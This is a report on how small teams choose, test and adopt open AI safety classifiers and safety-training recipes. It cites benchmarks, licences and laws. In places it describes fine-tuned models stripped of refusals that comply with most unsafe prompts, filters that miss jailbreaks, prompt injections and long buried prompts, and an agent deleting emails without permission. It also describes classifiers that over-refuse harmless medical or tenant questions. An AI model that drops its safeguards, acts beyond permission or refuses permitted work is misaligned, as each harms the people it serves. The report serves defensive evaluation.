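Sokhansanj then tested 20 models that appeared to have been modified and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for criminal instructions and election disinformation. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

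The judging was much more reliable than in Han and Takahashi's tests. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five AI judges with those labels. GPT-5, the judge used for the final results, matched the hand labels on whether a model had complied 99.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B matched them only 68.3% of the time, which is another reason to be cautious about judges based on smaller Llama models.

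The large gap is good evidence that the modified models refuse less, but the exact percentages apply only to these models and prompts. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models that appeared to have altered safeguards, so the 80.0% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. The study also compared group averages rather than each modified model with its own original. In January 2026, the same journal published a two-page note on *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The note is worth reading alongside the article before citing the exact figures.

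One of the unmodified models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14% and none of them exceeded 18%. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Qwen model to reason better, using output from its larger R1 model. If the fine-tuning caused the difference, even a large AI company can publish a less safe model without meaning to.

### Which developers an open recipe can help

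An open recipe best suits developers who add safety training to their models. It gives them examples they lack the resources to write themselves, but they still have to choose a suitable starting model, train it properly and test the result. Some of the 483 cards with safety notes come from this group. Others in the group used safety data without mentioning it, so nobody knows how large the group is.

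Other developers lose some of a model's safety without noticing, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that their fine-tuned models are less safe. This is their judgment rather than a survey result, but it is plausible, since a developer who fine-tunes a model to answer questions about leases has no obvious reason to check whether it still refuses to help with burglary.

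An open safety-training recipe could do the most good among these developers, because they want a safe model and already have the equipment to train one. They would only need to add safety examples to their data, which reduced the damage in earlier experiments, though often only partly. But they have to discover the problem first. Fraser and colleagues found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can have surprising effects on safety results, so a single good test result may be luck. A developer should repeat the test, and ideally the training too, before deciding that a model doesn't need repair.

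Developers who weaken refusals on purpose have no use for a recipe that restores them, and publishing better safety data won't change what they want. A startup that downloads one of their models could retrain it, but would usually do better to choose a different model.

Their reasons vary, however. The maker of one of the 19 fine-tunes describes it as a release for alignment research, and others may want a chatbot that doesn't refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen program. A recipe designed to limit over-refusal, such as WildJailbreak, might give that second group what they want while keeping refusals of harmful requests, but it won't help with developers who want a model that answers everything.

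## How well do open classifiers work once a small team has installed them?

In one large laboratory test, the open classifier that caught the most harmful text found 84% of it, but also flagged about 46% of the harmless text. Changing one setting would have cut those figures to 47% and about 7%. A small team's results therefore depend on which classifier it picks, how it sets the classifier up, and how rare harmful messages are in its product.

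### Laboratory comparisons and who ran them

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 English texts. All three researchers work at Domyn, an AI company, and none of the 14 models is listed as Domyn's own. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of naturally occurring text. The researchers counted these texts as harmful if Google's Perspective API scored their toxicity above 0.5. The rest came from three datasets of harmful material, so 54.7% of the final set was harmful.

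The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best recall, catching 83.97% of the harmful texts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard caught 77.3% and WildGuard 73.8%. Two larger models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, caught only 33.3% and 24.9%.

In *Shieldstral*, Mistral AI compared its classifier with ten others on 16 public benchmarks, three of them for images. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tied for first on text, with an average F1 score of 84.9. According to The Decoder, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 84.0 in Mistral AI's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 69.1 and ShieldGemma 9B scored 54.7. Mistral AI kept its test examples out of the training data, but it chose Shieldstral's final version partly using validation data from Aegis 2.0, which also supplied one of the benchmarks. This could give Shieldstral a small advantage.

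In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, and 2077.AI collected 32,460 examples from nine datasets and relabelled them all. Three commercial language models voted on each example, and people settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. The off-the-shelf classifiers labelled between 45% and 77% of the test examples correctly, with Qwen3Guard 4B scoring highest. The team was also promoting its own system, which combines several small classifiers.

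Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers specialist classifiers, OpenAI's moderation API and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts. The testing company worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It averages F1 over three datasets with equal weight, so each of the 450 prompts in XSTest counts about 11 times as much as each of the 5,083 in ToxicChat. This weighting suits a team that worries about over-blocking, because 250 of the XSTest prompts are harmless but contain alarming words. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single classifier is best for every product.

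Red Hat, which sells a software platform for running AI systems, tested a narrower kind of filter, one that detects jailbreaks and injected instructions. Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares two such filters on a roughly balanced set of prompts. A list of text patterns got 51.1% of the prompts right, barely better than guessing, while a small encoder model called DeBERTa got 88.9% right. The pattern list caught only 16.5% of the attacks, and DeBERTa caught 82.3%. Both wrongly flagged about 2 to 3% of the harmless prompts. Red Hat's smaller manual trials had already hinted that the pattern list was weak. These results don't carry over to classifiers for harmful content, but they show how much a homemade filter can miss.

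### Why the rankings disagree

The classifiers' rankings change from one test to the next. The table shows their F1 scores out of 100 for text, with model sizes in brackets where the tests used different sizes.

| Classifier | Harsh and colleagues | *Shieldstral* | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 38.0 | 84.9 | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6 (4B) | 84.0 (8B) | 79.0 (4B), 80.2 (8B) |
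| Llama Guard 4 12B | 46.8 | 69.1 | – |
| ShieldGemma | 58.6 (2B) | 54.7 (9B) | 75.1 (2B), 75.6 (9B) |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each test defines harm. In the Domyn test, Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues describe such models as dangerously conservative and suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords. A simpler explanation for the low profanity score is that Meta never trained the model to flag swearing, which isn't in its standard categories. Missing it wouldn't matter to a team that lets its users swear.

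gpt-oss-safeguard shows the same pattern. It caught about 81% of the texts from HarmBench, a set of explicit harmful requests, but 20% of the harmful texts from RealToxicityPrompts. Settings may have contributed too. Mistral AI ran the model at its highest reasoning effort, and each team wrote its own policies for it.

Some of the labels in the Domyn test may also cover text that the classifiers were not given. The researchers say they tested prompts and not responses, but the toxicity label averages the scores of a prompt and the text that follows it, and the labels in BeaverTails, another of the four sources, describe a question together with its answer. A classifier given only a harmless prompt would be scored as wrong for not flagging harm in the text that followed.

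Mistral AI's average probably includes two multilingual benchmarks, which would put English-only models such as ShieldGemma at a disadvantage. ShieldGemma's results also depend on the guideline it receives. Artificial Analysis gave it one broad guideline that covers much more than the four harms Google says it can detect.

These rankings don't measure how well a classifier works in a small team's own product. The team can use them to draw up a shortlist, and Qwen3Guard does well enough in all three columns of the table to be on it. The team then has to test the shortlisted classifiers on its own messages.

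### One flag in seven

Suppose a product receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The classifier catches 84 harmful messages and misses 16. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so about one in seven of its 579 flags is correct.

The classifier in this example is better than most of those in the tests above, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Harmful messages are more common in ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts that people sent to a public chatbot demonstration. Roughly 7% of them are toxic. At that rate, the classifier would catch 588 of the 700 harmful messages in every 10,000 and wrongly flag 465 harmless ones, so more than half its flags would be right. A public demonstration probably attracts more people who want to test its limits than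 a chatbot about leases does.

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should come first, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. They rank the 14 models by recall and leave out false-positive rates, but these follow from the recall and precision they report. The next table applies their results to the 10,000 messages. (For several models, though not for Qwen3Guard, the paper's chart of errors doesn't match its table of scores. The figures here use the table of scores.)

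| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages caught, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 84% | 5% | 84 | 495 | 1 in 7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84% | 46% | 84 | about 4,550 | 1 in 55 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 47% | 7% | 47 | about 680 | 1 in 16 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 77 | about 3,090 | 1 in 41 |
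| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 25 | about 710 | 1 in 30 |

The two Qwen rows show the same output from the same model and differ only in whether "controversial" texts count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). The researchers chose the strict setting. With the loose setting, the model would have ranked tenth instead of first.

They defend the choice by noting that strict mode catches 37 percentage points more of the harmful content. In their test set, it adds less than one false alarm for each additional catch, because more than half of that set is harmful. Among the 10,000 messages, of which about 100 are harmful, strict mode catches 37 more harmful ones and wrongly flags about 3,870 more harmless ones, or 104 false alarms for each additional catch.

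Prioritizing recall therefore makes sense only if missing a harmful message is more than about 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That could be true for a service used by suicidal teenagers, especially if a flag only sends the conversation to a trained person for review. It seems unlikely for the lease chatbot, which would refuse nearly half of its tenants' harmless questions.

Real users would probably trigger false alarms less often than this test did, because its harmless texts were unusually toxic. About 79% of them had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cutoff for harmful. But judging from the paper's results, Qwen3Guard in strict mode still flagged about a quarter of the texts that scored 0.3 or less.

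F1 only partly corrects for filters that flag too much. A filter that flagged every text in the Domyn test would have a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 70.7, higher than eight of the 14 classifiers. Red Hat Developer makes the same point with a two-line program that blocks everything and gets a perfect score on any test containing only dangerous prompts.

A team would do better to decide how many false alarms it can accept, then choose the classifier that catches the most harm at that rate. At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard in loose mode caught nearly twice as much harm as gpt-oss-safeguard. So the Domyn team may have picked the right model for many products, though its reason for choosing the strict setting doesn't apply to most of them.

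### Policies that don't fit the product

A classifier can do well on general safety tests and badly on a particular product's rules. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) measured the difference using ordinary safety benchmarks and two tests with custom policies. One custom test includes bans on financial and tax advice. The other covers exceptions to the usual rules, such as slurs in games or graphic descriptions in legal work and film. The three researchers work at NVIDIA, and one of the classifiers they tested, Aegis 2.0, is NVIDIA's.

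| Model | F1 on ordinary safety tests | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.2 | 68.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| The same chat model, trained to reason about safety | 84.1 | 87.8 |

WildGuard lost over 14 points, and it scored 60.4 on the test that bans financial and tax advice. An ordinary chat model with no classifier training did better on both custom tests. These results are unsurprising because WildGuard's standard prompt has no place for a policy. However well it scores on general harm, it is the wrong tool for a team that wants to enforce a rule against tax advice.

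A small team may be able to apply the remedy. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a reasoning model on only 500 examples, and it scored 86.4 on custom policies. However, they needed a very large model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the reasoning in those examples.

Mistral AI's experiments suggest that a classifier whose prompt accepts new rules won't necessarily apply them well. An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public datasets, caught 46.0% of violations when tested with questions based on an unfamiliar list of categories. Because 90.8% of its flags were right, a developer who checked only the flagged messages would have thought it was working well. Adding the generated examples of closely related harms to its training data raised the share of violations caught to 95.0%, but more than doubled the share of flags that were wrong. Mistral AI combined several versions to catch 85.7% of violations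 with 92.0% of flags right.

On the company's separate test of new policies, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1 score, 94.1, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. For a small team, the narrow gap matters more than the ranking, because Shieldstral is about a seventh of the size of gpt-oss-safeguard and answers in one word.

Training a classifier on the product's own categories can help much more than switching models. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers on about 20,600 of their relabelled examples, Llama Guard 3 8B went from 70.0% correct to 88.2%, and even the smallest models came within two points of the largest. Before fine-tuning, the classifiers were particularly bad at naming the right category. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 13.8 out of 100 on this, largely because its categories differ from the ones in the test. A team whose product shows a helpline number only when the label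 is "self-harm" needs to check that the classifier uses that label the same way the product does.

The gains shrank when the researchers tested the classifiers on messages from two datasets they had kept out of training. Overall accuracy stayed above 80%, probably because most of those messages were harmless, but F1 on the unsafe ones ranged from 36.9 for Qwen3Guard 8B to 66.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B. A small team that trains a classifier on purchased or borrowed data can expect a similar drop on messages from its own users.

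### Templates and thresholds

Artificial Analysis ran each model as its makers document, and *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier, compares it with rivals at the settings their makers recommend. Published scores therefore describe properly installed classifiers. A startup that installs one in a hurry might get worse results, but there is no published figure for how much worse, and none of these comparisons set out to measure the effect of a wrong template.

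GuardReasoner is a classifier trained to reason before it gives a verdict. In the Domyn test, Harsh and colleagues gave it a simplified prompt that asked for a single word, and it caught 51% of the harmful texts, a smaller share than an older model a tenth of its size. The prompt may have kept GuardReasoner from reasoning first. But the researchers didn't also run it with its normal prompt, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the simplified prompt caused.

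The Qwen3Guard result above is the best evidence on thresholds, since choosing between strict and loose mode works much like moving a threshold. Switching modes took one line of code and changed recall by 37 points. The other comparisons use default thresholds. Mistral AI, for example, tested both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma at 0.5, and a team that tuned either model's threshold on its own messages could do better than the published score.

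### Checking one side, other languages and long conversations

A team that checks only users' prompts will miss harmful answers to innocent requests, such as the advice, mentioned earlier, to steal a tiger. The Artificial Analysis and Domyn tests cover only prompts, so neither shows how well a classifier checks answers. The NVIDIA researchers tested both. WildGuard did about as well on answers (84.1) as on prompts (82.5), but the general Llama chat model did worse on answers (74.3) than on prompts (79.8), and so did a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason (61.5 on answers and 73.8 on prompts).

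Those scores don't measure how much harm gets through when one check is missing. We can estimate what a second check adds by assuming, optimistically, that the two make unrelated mistakes. If each catches 84% of harmful exchanges, together they catch 97.4%. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true figure would be lower. The second check would also raise false alarms from 5% of harmless exchanges to nearly 10%.

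Several popular classifiers support only English, so a team should check which languages a classifier supports before comparing scores. *Shieldstral* has the broadest language tests of these comparisons, with two multilingual benchmarks that cover 17 and 28 languages and contain about 71,000 examples. An average over that many languages can hide a bad result in one of them. A classifier that scored 85 in each of 27 languages and 30 in the last would still average 83. A team that serves Tamil speakers therefore needs a score for Tamil. If nobody has published one, the team should collect a few hundred Tamil messages and test the classifier on them.

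Harm can also build up over a long conversation without any single message looking dangerous. The Domyn and Artificial Analysis tests use single prompts or short texts, and Artificial Analysis lists conversations with several turns among the things that future tests should cover. Length can also cause a purely mechanical failure. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, note that many filters read only a limited amount of text, such as 4,096 tokens. They built a set of long prompts with the crucial instructions buried deep inside or scattered. (The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a filter that they included in their comparison.)

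A developer can test for this failure in an afternoon. The developer takes a message that the classifier reliably flags, puts it after 5,000 tokens of ordinary conversation, and runs the classifier on the whole text. If the classifier no longer flags it, the software is probably cutting off the end of the text. Repeating the test with the message at the beginning and in the middle would reveal other cuts.

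### Specialist subjects

Harmless work in specialist fields often sounds dangerous. The Decoder describes recent complaints about the filters on Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. In one outside test, the filters sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users said that the system had flagged the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. These individual complaints don't give a false-positive rate for medicine. But Anthropic has far more safety staff and test data than a startup, which suggests that a small clinic's chatbot could easily have the same problem.

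Miss rates vary at least as much as false-alarm rates. The Domyn test includes 591 harmful texts about health. MD-Judge, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, caught 86% of them, compared with 57% for Llama Guard 4 and 22% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The best classifier for suicide and self-harm caught 99% of those texts, but the test had only 173 of them, all from one dataset. Threats were the hardest category, and the 14 models caught an average of 43% of them.

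No classifier led in every category. EthicalEye, a small encoder, ranked eighth overall but had the highest recall for profanity (92%) and harassment (90%). It caught only 19% of the violent texts, so a team running a children's forum might reasonably use it to catch bullying and use something else for violence.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can do damage without writing anything offensive. Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting someone's emails without permission, which breaks a sensible rule for agents but may not fit any ordinary category of harmful content. A classifier that reads only the agent's final message, "I've cleaned up your inbox", would find nothing harmful in it.

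Researchers increasingly treat checking an agent's actions as a separate task from checking messages. *UniGuard* uses Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as baselines for ordinary messages, but AgentDoG for records of what an agent did. AgentDoG's developers designed it to find risks from tool use, feedback from the environment and multi-step tasks.

Red Hat's results are the most relevant to agents of those described here, because injected instructions are a common way to misdirect an agent. But even a filter that catches 82% of injected prompts doesn't check whether the agent then deletes the right file. Mo and colleagues' test set includes records of agents at work, but the overall scores combine results on those records with results on ordinary conversations. A startup that adds email or payment tools to its chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that its classifier's published score still applies.

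### Delay

Users notice a slow classifier even when it makes no mistakes. In Red Hat Developer's test on a laptop, the pattern list took a median of 14 milliseconds per prompt and DeBERTa took 45, both too short to bother anyone in a chat. But one in 20 of DeBERTa's checks took 294 milliseconds or longer, and users will wait on these slow checks more often if a product runs several checks one after another.

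Red Hat's article suggests running the fast pattern list before the slower DeBERTa model. But by the article's own figures, the list would have flagged only about 11% of the prompts, so DeBERTa would still have to process the other 89%. This setup makes more sense for a few exact phrases that the team knows it wants to block.

Large classifiers that explain their decisions take longer. Kuamr and colleagues estimate that a check by a general language model typically adds 5 to 10 times the delay of a dedicated classifier. Shortening the explanation reduces the delay a great deal. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained their model to reason in one sentence of about 15 tokens instead of 300, its F1 score stayed at 84.1 on ordinary safety tests but fell by about two points on custom policies.

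Artificial Analysis timed most of the classifiers it tested with one request at a time on NVIDIA's B200-class processors. That is a fair way to compare models, but a startup with a cheaper processor and several users at once will see longer delays. To find out how long, it would need to time the classifier on its own machine during its busiest hour.

### Attackers and ordinary users

Classifiers detect a smaller share of harmful messages when people deliberately try to get past them. That is a reason not to rely on a classifier alone, but a weak reason to leave one out, because most users aren't attackers. A teenager who asks how to hurt himself, or a tenant who threatens a landlord in anger, usually writes plainly. In the Domyn test, seven of the 14 classifiers caught at least 98% of the 103 HarmBench requests, which are explicit.

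A classifier also doesn't have to catch everything if the chat model refuses some requests itself. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 84% of the rest, 1.6% get through, compared with 10% for the model alone. This assumes the classifier does as well on the requests the model missed as on others. It probably does worse, since unusual wording can get past both, so the true share would be between 1.6% and 10%.

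A classifier helps most when the model's own refusals are weak, as in a fine-tune that has lost some of them. A better model doesn't reduce the classifier's false alarms, though. If the model already refuses nearly everything harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of messages may annoy thousands of users for each harmful answer it prevents.

### Measurements from live products

All the scores above come from researchers and companies running classifiers on prepared test sets. None measures how many harmful answers a small team's users saw before and after the team installed an open classifier.

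*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* is the closest thing to a field report, and it describes a central filter that the Singapore government runs in production for public-service chatbots. The filter's designers tested it on a mixture of harmless questions from real chatbots and automatically generated attacks, and found that a fast general-purpose model was an effective judge. But the filter uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a closed model, and the test measured detection on a prepared dataset without comparing the chatbots before and after the filter was installed. The paper therefore shows that such a check can run in a live service, but gives little evidence of what a startup would gain from an open classifier such as Llama Guard.

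Live traffic appears to be harder to moderate than test sets. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of language models moderating real-world data, which found that the models were good at leaving acceptable content alone but caught as little as 43.1% of violations.

A small team could measure the effect of its own classifier by running it for a month to record labels without blocking anything, then turning on blocking for the next month. In both months, people would read a random sample of the answers that users received and count the harmful ones. Reading only the flagged messages would leave out every harmful one that the classifier missed.

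Field measurement is difficult because it requires a large sample. If 1% of answers are harmful, a reader has to check 10,000 answers to find about 100 harmful ones. At 20 seconds each, that takes nearly 56 hours, and the team has to do it twice. If only 0.1% of answers are harmful, the same precision would take ten times as long. A three-person startup will rarely spend that time, which may help explain why laboratory scores are so much easier to find than field measurements.

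The team can still catch the worst mistakes with less work. It can read 200 flagged messages, which takes about an hour, to estimate what share are false alarms. It can also send in a few dozen harmful test messages each week to confirm that the classifier still blocks them. These checks would show if the classifier had stopped working or was blocking half the customers, but they wouldn't measure how much harm it prevents.

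## What leads a small team to adopt these tools or pass them over?

Even when a classifier is free, a small team has to spend time choosing it, writing a policy, testing it and dealing with whatever it flags. A team is likely to pass the tool over when that work falls on a founder who has a product to ship. It has more reason to adopt one when a law requires a safeguard, when a supplier or customer asks for one, or when another organisation has already done part of the work. The evidence comes mostly from practitioners and from organisations that supply the tools. There seems to be no survey of a representative group of small teams on why they did or didn't install a classifier.

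### Obstacles that practitioners describe

The most complete list of obstacles comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. François and colleagues reported its findings and updated them in April 2025. They found that many open safety tools duplicated one another and often didn't work together. Without common standards, developers spent more time, and therefore more money, adding safety measures to their products.

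Safety-training data had the same problem. A threat might be labeled harassment in one dataset and violence in another, so a developer who combines the two has to relabel the examples. Developers had plenty of datasets to choose from but little accessible guidance on what each was good for.

The choice of filters was narrow in early 2025. Of the 20 filters and filtering toolkits the convening compared, 13 worked only in English, only one accepted images, and 18 provided no explanations with their results. A team building a chatbot for Polish tenants would have found none that officially supported Polish. Some filters were also trained on ordinary text but used on conversations.

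François and colleagues call the lack of thorough guidance a major hurdle to adoption. Developers wanted a practical "cookbook" to help them choose policies and tools for their product, language and legal system. This is the judgment of a well-informed group that included people from Meta, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, but we can't tell from it how many developers gave up on a classifier for lack of instructions.

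Several of the gaps have since narrowed. gpt-oss-safeguard outputs explanations for its decisions, Shieldstral accepts images, and Ponak and colleagues have published a guide to choosing a model. But each new release is one more tool for developers to compare, so the duplication may be worse than in 2024.

### Delay, false alarms and staff time

A filter on a live chatbot has to be fast, and the most accurate model may be too slow. François and colleagues suggest using a small classifier, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, during the chat and a large one, such as the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, to check the logs later. The larger model then finds harmful answers only after users have read them. Even the small classifier may need too much memory for an app that runs on a phone.

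False alarms may also drive customers away. A tenant whose harmless question gets a stock refusal twice in a row may stop using the product, and the startup wouldn't know why. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many users small products lose this way, so a founder who leaves out a classifier for fear of losing users is guessing, as is one who assumes the loss will be small.

Some of the content that software flags needs human review. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes what a company needs after software flags possible child sexual abuse material: trained reviewers, somewhere for them to work, a record of each decision, and a reliable way to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. According to ROOST, many developers without a full-time safety team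 have been unable to build all this.

The lease chatbot needs much less than this because its software can block a request for help with forgery without human review. A startup whose users upload or generate images has much more work to do, and the classifier is a small part of it.

### What the licences allow

Licences rarely stop a startup from using a safety classifier. Of the 20 filters and toolkits that François and colleagues compared, only three had non-commercial licences. Two of those check factual accuracy, and the third analyses sentiment and hate speech. The main safety classifiers all allow commercial use, though some come with conditions.

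| Classifier | Licence | What a startup should know |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Products that contain the model must display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy. |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Community License | The terms are similar, but the use policy withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the EU. |
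| ShieldGemma | Gemma Terms of Use | Google forbids certain uses. A startup that passes the model on must pass on those limits too. |
| WildGuard | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use and modification are allowed, but Hugging Face asks for contact details before the download. |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use and modification are allowed. |
| Shieldstral | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use and modification are allowed. |

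Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the work as long as they keep its notices. It's the easiest licence for a team without a lawyer. The EU restriction matters most for Llama Guard 4, because it accepts images. A startup in Berlin should get legal advice before relying on it, or use Mistral AI's Shieldstral, which also accepts images and is licensed under Apache 2.0.

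Gated access, where a developer has to log in and accept terms before downloading a model, is a small nuisance for one person at a laptop but can cause more trouble in production. A new server needs the developer's access token to fetch the model, and the download fails if the token has expired. The team can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the files.

Dataset licences are a more serious obstacle for startups that want to use safety-training recipes. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have Creative Commons licences that exclude commercial use, so a company that trains a paid product on them takes a legal risk unless it gets permission. University research groups usually don't have this problem. Startups can more freely use Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has the permissive MIT licence, and WildJailbreak, which allows commercial use with attribution once the developer accepts Ai2's guidelines.

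### Who keeps the tools up to date

Developers can keep using an open classifier even if its maker loses interest, because they already have the weights. But people invent new jailbreaks, and products change. François and colleagues warn that both the main model and its classifier may need retraining when the text passing through a system changes.

By November 2026, the English-only WildGuard and the original ShieldGemma models were more than two years old. Llama Guard 4 was about 19 months old, Qwen3Guard nearly 14 months, gpt-oss-safeguard just over a year, and Shieldstral three months. A two-year-old classifier wasn't trained on jailbreaks invented last spring, but age alone doesn't make a classifier bad. Qwen3Guard beat newer models in some of the tests described earlier.

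It is unclear whether Meta still develops Llama Guard. The company released Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 in the same month as Llama 4. Meta's leading models are now closed, so it has less reason to publish a matching classifier. A startup that already uses Llama Guard has no urgent need to replace it, but a team choosing its first classifier can't assume there will be a fifth version.

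Other companies can take over some of the upkeep, as NVIDIA did when it built a newer safety classifier on Llama 3.1. It is probably most dependable when the maker uses the tool in its own business. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that Roblox, the games platform, runs versions of the models it plans to release. The models flag personal information, early signs of child endangerment, and abuse in voice chat. The voice classifier covers 30 languages and catches 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%. These tools would suit a small games studio much better than a company with a text chatbot.

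### What the law requires

The laws most likely to apply to small chatbot companies require a result or a procedure and let the company choose the method. None of the laws discussed here requires a safety classifier, although using one could help a company comply.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. As enacted, it has no exemption for small companies, but it excludes bots used only for customer service and some other business purposes. The operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A person injured by a violation can sue for the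 greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

An AI companion startup can refer suicidal users to a crisis line only if its software detects them. Llama Guard 3 has a category for suicide and self-harm, so the software could show a crisis number whenever the classifier applies that label. The startup could also use a moderation API, a custom classifier or the chat model itself. The law therefore gives the company a strong reason to check messages, but no particular reason to use an open classifier.

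The EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless it's obvious. The EU has postponed the Act's heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI-generated intimate imagery of the kind that "nudifying" apps produce. This ban is unlikely to affect a text-only lease chatbot, but it is a serious concern for a startup that lets users edit photos. A text classifier might miss an innocent-sounding request, so the startup would also need to check the finished picture.

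US federal law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that installs a detector is therefore likely to create more work for itself, because it has to report the cases it finds.

François and colleagues say that where regulation is missing or still changing, the risk to a company's reputation often remains a key reason to add safety measures. That reason is probably weaker for an unknown startup than for a large company. The risk of lawsuits may also affect the decision. According to Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps*, OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that chatbot use played a role in suicides. But OpenAI is one of the world's largest AI companies, so these cases are weak evidence of how a court would treat a small deployer. It is also unclear how much a classifier would help in court,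 since its logs could be evidence both that the company took precautions and that it knew about a danger.

### Pressure from suppliers, app stores and customers

A company that rents its model is accountable to the supplier. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, says that developers are responsible for making sure their users obey the law. It recommends that each request include a "safety identifier", a code that represents one user without revealing their name. OpenAI can then trace misuse to that user, so the whole company is less likely to lose access.

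A startup built on OpenAI's models could have to shut down if it lost access, so it is under pressure to use safety tools. But it can already use OpenAI's free Moderation API. A startup that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more to gain from an open classifier, but it doesn't face the same pressure because no model supplier can cut it off.

App stores also set conditions. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive material within the app. A report button meets this rule without a classifier. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to have a filter for objectionable material but doesn't specify what kind.

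Business customers could put more pressure on a small team to adopt a classifier. A housing association that wants to buy the lease chatbot might send a security questionnaire asking how the startup prevents harmful answers. Naming a well-known classifier is an easy reply, which might lead the team to choose Llama Guard over a less familiar model that catches more. The customer would learn more by asking for test results, because a startup can truthfully say that it uses Llama Guard even if it blocks nothing that the classifier flags. Payment companies may ask similar questions of businesses that sell adult content. It is unknown how often such questions lead a small team to install a classifier.

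### ROOST and ready-made help

ROOST tries to reduce the work for small teams. According to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*, the four companies launched the non-profit in early 2025, with child safety as its first priority. Partner companies supply money and technical expertise. François and colleagues credit Columbia and Mozilla with launching ROOST, and Camille François now works with it. Some participants in the convening went on to build ROOST, so the convening's call for shared safety tools is also an argument for their own organisation.

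ROOST's main product for reviewers is Coop, which puts flagged content in a queue, records what people decide and sends reports to NCMEC. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), Coop began as Cove, a paid moderation service used by companies such as Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and released a first version of Coop in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. It spent several months rebuilding the service so that other organisations could run it themselves. If Cove had only published its code, most startups could not have spared the time to do that work.

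ROOST also maintains Osprey, a rules engine that detects and stops abuse as it happens. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. These are social and messaging platforms, and Discord is a large company, so their use of it is weak evidence of what AI startups do.

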